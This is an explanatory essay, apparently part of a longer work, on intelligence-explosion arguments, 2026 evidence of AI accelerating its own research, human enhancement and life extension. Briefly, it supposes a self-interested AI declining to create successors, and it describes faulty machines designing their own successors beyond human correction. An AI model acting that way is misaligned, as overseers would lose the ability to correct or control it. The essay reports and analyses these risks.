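The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could attack its parts one at a time. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+. His argument could therefore succeed even if all of Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates are wrong.

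Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, whereas Hassabis's forecast implies it would take less than twenty.

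The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the method to get geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, since a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. But with machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. Current AI comes from machine learning, so the step to AI+ looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

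The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its makers can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on, 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Chalmers thought this thesis was the best target for critics. A journal then published 26 commentaries on his article, and in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, he wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

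The conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters," meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. A war or an energy shortage could do this, and so could a lack of will. People might decide against building AI+ or actively prevent it, and an AI+, like Good's selfish machine, might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers considers these motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge had used the same reasoning to call the singularity unavoidable, but Chalmers thinks prevention is possible, though perhaps not indefinitely.

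### How fast would it go?

A series of better and better machines is an explosion only if it goes fast enough. In a simple model, I is the intelligence of the best machines, and these machines do the research that improves them:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here k sets the initial pace, and p measures how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further gains. Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge has the same form. If I starts at 1, the solution is I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)) for p ≠ 1, and I(t) = e^(kt) for p = 1. With k = 0.05 a year, the results are as follows.

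| p | I after 10 years | I after 20 years | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | twice as long as the one before |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 1.4 times as long as the one before |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | the same as the one before |
| 2 | 2 | no finite value | half as long as the one before |

When p = 2, the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, which add up to 20 years. Successive doublings get shorter only if p is greater than 1, which the proportionality thesis does not guarantee. If every generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last and takes equally long to build, growth is exponential and p = 1. Chalmers gets faster growth by adding that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than human brains.

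Measuring p from the early part of such a curve would be hard. With p = 1.1, intelligence reaches 2.87 after 20 years, barely more than the 2.72 it reaches with p = 1, although only the first curve goes to infinity, in year 200. The value of p also depends on the scale. If intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, it grows linearly on a logarithmic version of that scale, so p is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. Chalmers acknowledges this problem and answers that the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by much greater intelligence.

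Yudkowsky gave an example of the case p = 2 in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the next in six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

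This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. It also assumes that the AI researchers can replace the whole human chip industry from the first day, that nothing has to wait for a factory or an experiment, and that physics sets no limit. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

Waiting time alone changes the result a great deal. Suppose each doubling also requires a fixed three months to manufacture and install the new hardware. The intervals never fall below three months, so speed never becomes infinite. But ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take only about six and a half years. With a fixed delay of three years, the same ten doublings take about 34 years.

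### Diminishing returns

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, an "intelligence fizzle." If each equal step in research needs several times more computing than the last, as in Quiggin's example of weather forecasting, millions of artificial von Neumanns would accomplish only a little more than one would, and might not be worth building. He also describes a middle case, "intelligence combustion," in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.

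Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues, in what he admits is a great oversimplification, that the evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. His better argument is that humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in their own brains. Farming, science and computers did not let anyone grow a larger brain or speed up its neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms. This is a good reason to doubt that human economic history sets a limit on AI, but it does not establish how large the returns on such reinvestment would be.

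Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Chalmers picks one of the most successful inventors in history and leaves out the colleagues and earlier work he depended on. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the explosion requires scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has defended them adequately. Thorstad is disputing the strong claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A slower or smaller explosion would need weaker assumptions.

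Bloom's research on Moore's law supports the skeptics less than it may seem to. Keeping the law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That is only about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. Ideas did become harder to find, but if the improved chips could have done the research themselves, the supply of researchers would have grown faster than the difficulty. The value of p depends on whether output more than doubles when research effort doubles. If it does, the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

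### Where the bottlenecks are

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought applies this test to three feedback loops, each with a different bottleneck. In the first, AI improves software, including the algorithms and data used to train AI. In the second, AI designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, which includes mining the materials and running the factories.

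Software has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months and smaller improvements take less. The main uncertainty is whether returns are high enough. Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software progress, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so p could easily fall on either side of 1. Forethought puts the chance that this loop would accelerate on its own at about 50 percent.

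Chip design seems to offer better returns, but the delays are longer. Researchers have to run experiments in the physical world, and factories need months to adopt a new design and many more to print a large stock of chips. Much of the knowledge also passes from one specialist to another, so there is less data for training an AI. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 65 percent.

Diminishing returns are least worrying in chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if they have enough materials. Forethought puts the chance that this loop accelerates at about 80 percent, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Of the three loops, then, the faster a loop is, the less likely it is to accelerate. Forethought puts the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip design together and 90 percent for all three. It calls its numbers "very rough,"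 and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The delay in a feedback process can matter more than the size of the return. Yudkowsky recounts that in the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of these arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products, and because the reaction depended on them, it doubled only every two minutes. If the return had been the same but all the neutrons had arrived promptly, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Any feedback process has both a return and a delay, though Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

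The software loop has a further problem, because the number of chips stays roughly fixed while the algorithms improve. Some new algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in big ones. Part of the estimated past progress in algorithms may therefore have come from growing computing power, which a software explosion would lack. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against a software explosion but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure progress in algorithms every few months, too short a time for their computing power to grow much. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

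Work that machines can't do is another bottleneck. If AI does 90 percent of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI becomes. That limit remains until machines can do the remaining tasks too.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The growth equation treats intelligence as a single quantity, but many researchers doubt that it is one. Chalmers replies that the argument works without this assumption. It requires some ability such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming is a plausible example. That ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons.

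This answers the objection that the argument is meaningless, but programming ability might still explode while the ability to settle political conflicts hardly changes. Chalmers thinks better designers could at least build other systems with the missing abilities. That seems more plausible for abilities people can test quickly, such as proving theorems, than for wisdom, because a designer needs some way to recognize success.

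### The evidence from 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

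These figures are good evidence that the feedback loop has begun to close. In the growth equation, p = 0 means that better machines do not speed up research, which is hard to believe of a company whose agents complete tasks like these. But the figures do not show whether p is above 1. Two measurements can show that success doubled in seven months, but not whether the improvement is speeding up. Human researchers and additional computing also contributed to the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers delegated. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks than in March, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit the agents.

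A second body of evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. The evaluation organization METR analyzed the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

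This looks much more like an explosion, but there is a simpler explanation. A writer on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Its models would then have benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from computing power the company had not yet used. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation. It fits the history of the models, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

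Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and completed tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. To estimate p from loss, researchers would need to know how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's ability to do research, and nobody has a reliable conversion.

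Broader measures of capability have not shown the same sudden change in 2026. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the gap could be explained by differences in how well models use long outputs. The earlier record also looks more like a change of method than steady feedback. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that two straight lines were the best fit for each of those three. The lines meet around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If p were above 1 on these scales, the curve should keep getting steeper instead of bending once.

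In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, more than a year apart. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that it had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning. This pattern is a good reason not to attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI doing AI research, though it does not rule out some contribution.

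The evidence so far therefore fits values of p both above and below 1. Better evidence would compare the pace of progress at different levels of AI help, with computing and human effort held constant. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which may make such comparisons more difficult.

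### Why control of the first systems becomes the central risk

If p is above 1, a small percentage lead grows. Suppose two groups of machines improve separately with p = 2 and k = 0.05, and one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1. After 18 years the first has reached 110 and the second only 10. With p = 1 the first would still be just 10 percent ahead, and with p = 0.5 its percentage lead would have shrunk. People who expect an explosion therefore care very much which system comes first and what goals it has, because others might not be able to restrain it later.

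The first systems would also design their successors. Chalmers expects a system that values scientific progress to create successors that value it too, and the same could happen with a harmful or mistaken aim. An engineer who finds a fault in an ordinary product can correct it in the next version, but in an intelligence explosion the faulty machine would design the next version itself, perhaps before anyone noticed the fault. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the Singularity Institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Good's condition does not solve this problem, because people would have to control the machine before they could safely rely on its advice about control.

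The urgency depends on which feedback loop comes first. An explosion that needs new factories would give people years to notice mistakes, and Forethought expects it to spread power across many companies and countries. A software explosion could happen within a few companies and would concentrate power among those who owned the chips and algorithms.

This is why some AI developers now want to control the pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki has since proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive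 self-improvement without human oversight," and published Anthropic's loss curve. But Kaplan also warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better ways to train the next ones.

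## Making human minds more capable

Good's feedback loop could also run on human minds. Intelligence amplification (IA) means reaching greater-than-human intelligence by adding to human minds instead of building separate machine minds. The idea is about as old as Good's, and some of the people most afraid of AI now see it as one of the best hopes of surviving AI.

### From Engelbart to Vinge

The engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research program in a report to the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined the goal as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart pointed out that people affect the world only through limited channels, such as speech and the hands, and learn about it only through the senses. Their abilities therefore depend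 heavily on the language, tools and methods they have learned to use. He tied a pencil to a brick to measure how much the weight slowed a writer down, and suggested that civilization would have developed differently if all pencils had been that hard to use.

Engelbart wanted to use computers to improve people's tools. His researchers would use each new tool first, to help them build the next. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen, and most office workers now use later versions of all three.

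In 1993 Vinge argued that intelligence amplification (IA) was "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on human intelligence should be easier than working out what people are and then building machines that are all of that. He thought IA was already happening, mostly unnoticed, because every improvement in access to information adds a little to natural intelligence. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence.

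Events since then have counted against this argument. Evolution produced the brain but no instructions for redesigning it, so anyone who wants to do that still has to understand the brain, and nobody understands it well. AI developers avoided this obstacle because they can train a neural network without knowing what human intelligence consists of.

### Which kinds of enhancement would count

By Vinge's broad standard, every better search engine is a small example of intelligence amplification (IA). But people have used calculators for decades without causing a singularity. A human-computer team would come closer if it could do what neither the best person nor the best machine could do alone, and used that ability to build better teams. For a drug to come closer, it would have to produce a mind well outside the human range. Genetic selection might eventually produce such a mind.

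A participant in *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. The new version works about as well, since improving people is also an intellectual activity. Another participant objected that even a person far more intelligent than von Neumann would not have time to master every field, which Good's definition requires.

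The delay is a bigger problem, because children take about twenty years to become researchers. Even if each generation were twice as capable as the last, ten doublings would take two centuries. Machines that had to wait three years for each new set of hardware would take about 34 years to achieve the same ten doublings. Genetic enhancement could still bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense, but it would not be the sudden runaway that Good described. The enhanced people might also build an ultraintelligent machine long before the two centuries had passed.

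### People and computers as a team

Vinge's proposed IA projects included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Chess programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wondered what a person could do with one. Such teams did well for a time. In 2005 two American amateurs with several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

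Chess is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

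The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied.

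If that explanation is right, human-computer teams are a temporary stage in each field. As AI improves, more tasks will come to resemble the hotel-review task rather than the bird task. A team can avoid the loss by always accepting the AI's answer, but then the AI supplies all the intelligence.

The experiments still leave some room for hope. Most involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, and only three divided the work in advance so that people and AI each did what they were best at. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could be due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, which matter most for a singularity. All the experiments predate current AI systems, which are better than people at many more things.

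### Drugs

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities through drugs, genetics, devices or other means. Drugs are the easiest to test. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, raised performance on mental tasks by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, better known as Ritalin, raised it by 0.21, and amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, gains of that size would be about two and three points. The studies tested short-term effects, so they provide little evidence about years of use.

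Bostrom did not expect much from such drugs either, according to *SRG 4*. One participant in that discussion put the average gain from giving iodine to people who lack it at three or four IQ points. Iodine is therefore a good public health measure, but neither iodine nor a stimulant produces a mind beyond the human range.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection starts with in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

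In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much this could raise intelligence. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains, they assumed that one couple's embryos would differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten would then gain 11.5 points on average over choosing at random. This treats the embryos' potential as something parents can know exactly. With an imperfect score, the expected gain is

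gain = i(n) × s × r

where s is the standard deviation among the embryos, r is the correlation between the score and the embryos' real genetic differences, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos i is 1.54, and 1.54 × 7.5 × 1 gives Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out the gain with scores that already existed. They found about 2.5 IQ points. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that they assumed five embryos, the typical number from one cycle of IVF, and simulated the embryos' genomes from real genetic data. With s at 7.5, their result implies that r was only about 0.29. The formula then gives these average gains in IQ points:

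| Embryos to choose from | Perfect prediction | Scores available in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.4 |

The two estimates are therefore compatible. Most of the gap between 11.5 and 2.5 comes from the quality of the prediction, and a small part from the number of embryos. Better scores would help much more than extra embryos, up to a limit. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the ceiling at 9 points when selecting the best of ten embryos, because the usual scores cover only some kinds of genetic variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at about 6.

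An average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's result. In data from large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab. The scores are much less accurate for people without European ancestry, and older women usually have fewer embryos to choose from. Selecting for intelligence may also raise the risk of anorexia and autism, because the variants linked to them overlap with those that raise IQ.

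Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, but companies sell it. Nucleus Genomics predicts embryos' intelligence and screens them for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, as CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over a random embryo is only roughly seven points. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from models, not from children.

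Small average gains would matter more if everyone had them. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the population's average rose by 2.5 points and the spread stayed the same, such people would be about 1.7 times as common. With a rise of 11.5 points, they would be more than nine times as common. That could speed up science a good deal. But average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century without producing a singularity, and Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of ordinary selection over the next fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic.

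### Many generations in a laboratory

Their more radical proposal was iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Five rounds might take two and a half years, since no one would have to grow up between rounds. If every round gained 11.5 points, the total would be nearly 60, though later rounds would gain less as selection used up the useful variation. At 3.3 points a round, five rounds would gain about 16.

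*Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Researchers have done this in mice, and the entry cites a median forecast of 2036 for the first human birth by this method. Researchers would also need genetic scores that still work far outside the range of people who have ever lived, which nobody can check in advance because there are no such people to study.

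Editing genes directly could reduce the number of rounds. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, hopes to show that editing embryos is safe enough for making babies. It is targeting genes that cause disease. Intelligence is a much harder target because it depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect.

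### Smarter people to solve alignment

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose enhancing researchers so that they can solve the alignment problem. Their purpose differs from that of most parents who buy embryo screening, who are thinking of their own child.

They think the problem has a solution but that people are too prone to fooling themselves to find it. Medieval alchemists were sure they were close to making gold and could not tell that they were wrong. Scientists usually correct such errors through trial and error, but a failure with superintelligence might kill everyone. They argue that AI systems cannot safely solve the problem instead, because a system able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. People "one or two steps"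 beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalizations and stop expecting ideas to work when they do not. These people would also be "pre-aligned," with the same kind of brain and the same basic social motives as everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance human researchers depends on halting AI development rather than outpacing it, because the enhanced researchers might need decades. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that the two seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

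Work toward the plan is at an early stage. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, invites biologists, investors and policymakers to get in touch, and lists proposals from faster embryo selection to editing genes in adult brains. It adds that smarter people might also write better treaties, and that faster medical progress would weaken the case for rushing to build AI.

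tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defends the general idea with a "reversal test." Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest, so raising it should probably help. The weak point is the first step. A less intelligent humanity might never manage to build a superintelligence, and would be safer from that danger at least, though perhaps worse at handling others.

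Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, was once unsure whether making people smarter would do more good or harm. Its *New Paper* (2013) pointed out that smarter people might be wiser, but might also build dangerous AI sooner, because work on AI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe. A halt to AI development would remove much of this worry, as long as it still held once people were more capable than those who designed it.

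### Would enhanced people be safe?

Vinge had hoped that IA would turn out to be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he could not say so. He wrote that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" and that people have evolved to see competition as deadly. On this view, inheriting human motives is part of the danger, because a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one descended from predators and prey.

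*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) argues that enhanced humans seem harder to align than AI systems. People want power and status, clever people can plan betrayals, and wealth and power often corrupt people. Developers can read at least some of an AI system's reasoning, stop it, return it to an earlier state, retrain it and test thousands of copies, but nobody can do these things to a person. An experiment on the genes behind honesty would take about twenty years per attempt and would also raise ethical problems. Developers have to align an AI system only once before copying it, while every enhanced person would be different.

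The disagreement is partly about how many people to enhance. Beren imagines a program on the scale of today's spending on data centers. At $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million people annually with abilities far beyond the current human range, and society would soon depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a small group with modest enhancements, and they acknowledge that it might try to seize power. Their safeguards are to choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. But nobody can see altruism in an embryo, so with genetic selection the choice would have to wait until the children had grown up, and those not chosen would be just as intelligent.

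People are much harder to inspect than AI systems, as Beren says, but access is useful only to someone who knows what to look for, and humanity has thousands of years of experience in judging human character. That experience probably still applies to small enhancements, but it would help much less with minds as far beyond von Neumann's as his was beyond the average.

### Decades of waiting

Beren estimates that the technology needs another 15 to 30 years, and that the first children would then need 20 years to grow up. With time for them to do their work, the total is at least 40 to 50 years. If AGI arrives within two or three years, as Hassabis expects, even a child conceived today would grow up far too late.

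A supporter quoted in *New cause area*, a 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if AGI is 40 or 50 years away. That is true, but few forecasters now expect AGI to take that long. Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up, but nobody has shown that changing an already developed brain can work. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on the halt.

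### Inequality and eugenics

D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families already pay for a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. At present the advantage is a few uncertain points, which adds little to what wealth already buys, but it would matter more as the technology improved. Technology good enough to produce researchers beyond Einstein could also create a hereditary upper class. Public funding could spread the benefit, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether governments should subsidize enhancement or ban it.

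Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* connects embryo screening to eugenics, the early twentieth-century movement that led to forced sterilization and mass murder. Defenders of screening usually reply that governments forced eugenics on people, whereas parents now choose for themselves. But Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If most other parents select for intelligence, those who refuse may feel they are putting their own child at a disadvantage.

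Parental choice is also a poor defense of a program to produce alignment researchers, because the purpose comes from outside the family. The children could refuse the work, and a program that respected their refusal could not count on having a team. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the ethical problems have to be weighed against extinction, and that modest enhancement would be good in itself. The first answer depends on the plan's chance of success, which they call very uncertain. The public has so far not accepted the second. In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF had similarly low approval until the first healthy baby was born in 1978.

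## Life extension and the hope of escaping death

Some of the best-known writers on the singularity regard death as the problem, and they want greater intelligence soon because they expect it to cure aging in time for them. A program that needs forty or fifty years is of little use to people who will die before it finishes. Immortality is close to the center of Kurzweil's work, while Vinge in 1993 mentioned it only as one of the things people might get if everything went well.

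### From Condorcet to cryonics

The hope of escaping death is much older than computers. In the 1790s the French philosopher Condorcet wondered whether medicine would one day advance until people died only from "extraordinary accidents" or from bodily decline that came later and later. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the passage, in which Condorcet adds that people would not become immortal, but that the average lifespan might have no fixed limit. Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira, with a few friends, and see America a hundred years later. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, thought humanity's common task was to use science to bring back everyone who had ever died, because the living owed it to their ancestors.

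Franklin's wish became a practical proposal in 1962, when the American teacher Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the practice of storing a dead person at a very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Ettinger reasoned that chemical activity stops in liquid nitrogen while medicine keeps improving, so a frozen patient can wait. Two of the first cryonics organizations went bankrupt and let the bodies thaw. Ice crystals also turned out to do massive damage to cells. Surviving organizations now use protective chemicals to reduce the ice, but nobody has revived a frozen person.

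### Kurzweil's bridges

Kurzweil was 22 when his father died of a heart attack at 57. He traces his interest in future technology to that loss, according to the 2025 book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published a health guide for people who want to be alive when aging becomes curable. In *From Fantastic Voyage*, they describe three "bridges." The first is their own health program, which should keep readers alive until the second, when biotechnology can change genes and regrow tissue. That should keep them alive until the third, when nanotechnology and AI may let them live indefinitely.

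Kurzweil follows the plan himself. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying he takes about 80 pills a day, with freezing as his fallback. The 2025 essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes such plans as attempts to synchronize a person's lifetime with scientific progress, and gives Steve Jobs as an example of someone for whom that progress came too late.

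Several of Kurzweil's dates have passed. In 2004 he and Grossman wrote that, according to many experts, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year "within a decade." That autumn, the Washington Post's *Kurzweil’s Quest For Eternal Youth Sets Group Abuzz* (2004) reported his belief that therapies would stop and even reverse aging in 10 to 20 years. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he told a festival audience that by 2029 diligent people would gain a full year for each year they lived. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that by October 2025 the date was "roughly 2032," and he kept to it in 2026. The forecast has slipped from 2014 to 2032 in about 21 years, or roughly ten months per year.

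Kurzweil and Grossman count opposition to life extension among their "enemies" and write that even minor delays will cause millions of deaths. To people who see the singularity as a rescue from death, anyone who urges caution appears to be contributing to those deaths. A later section discusses how much danger a longer life would justify.

### Four things people might want

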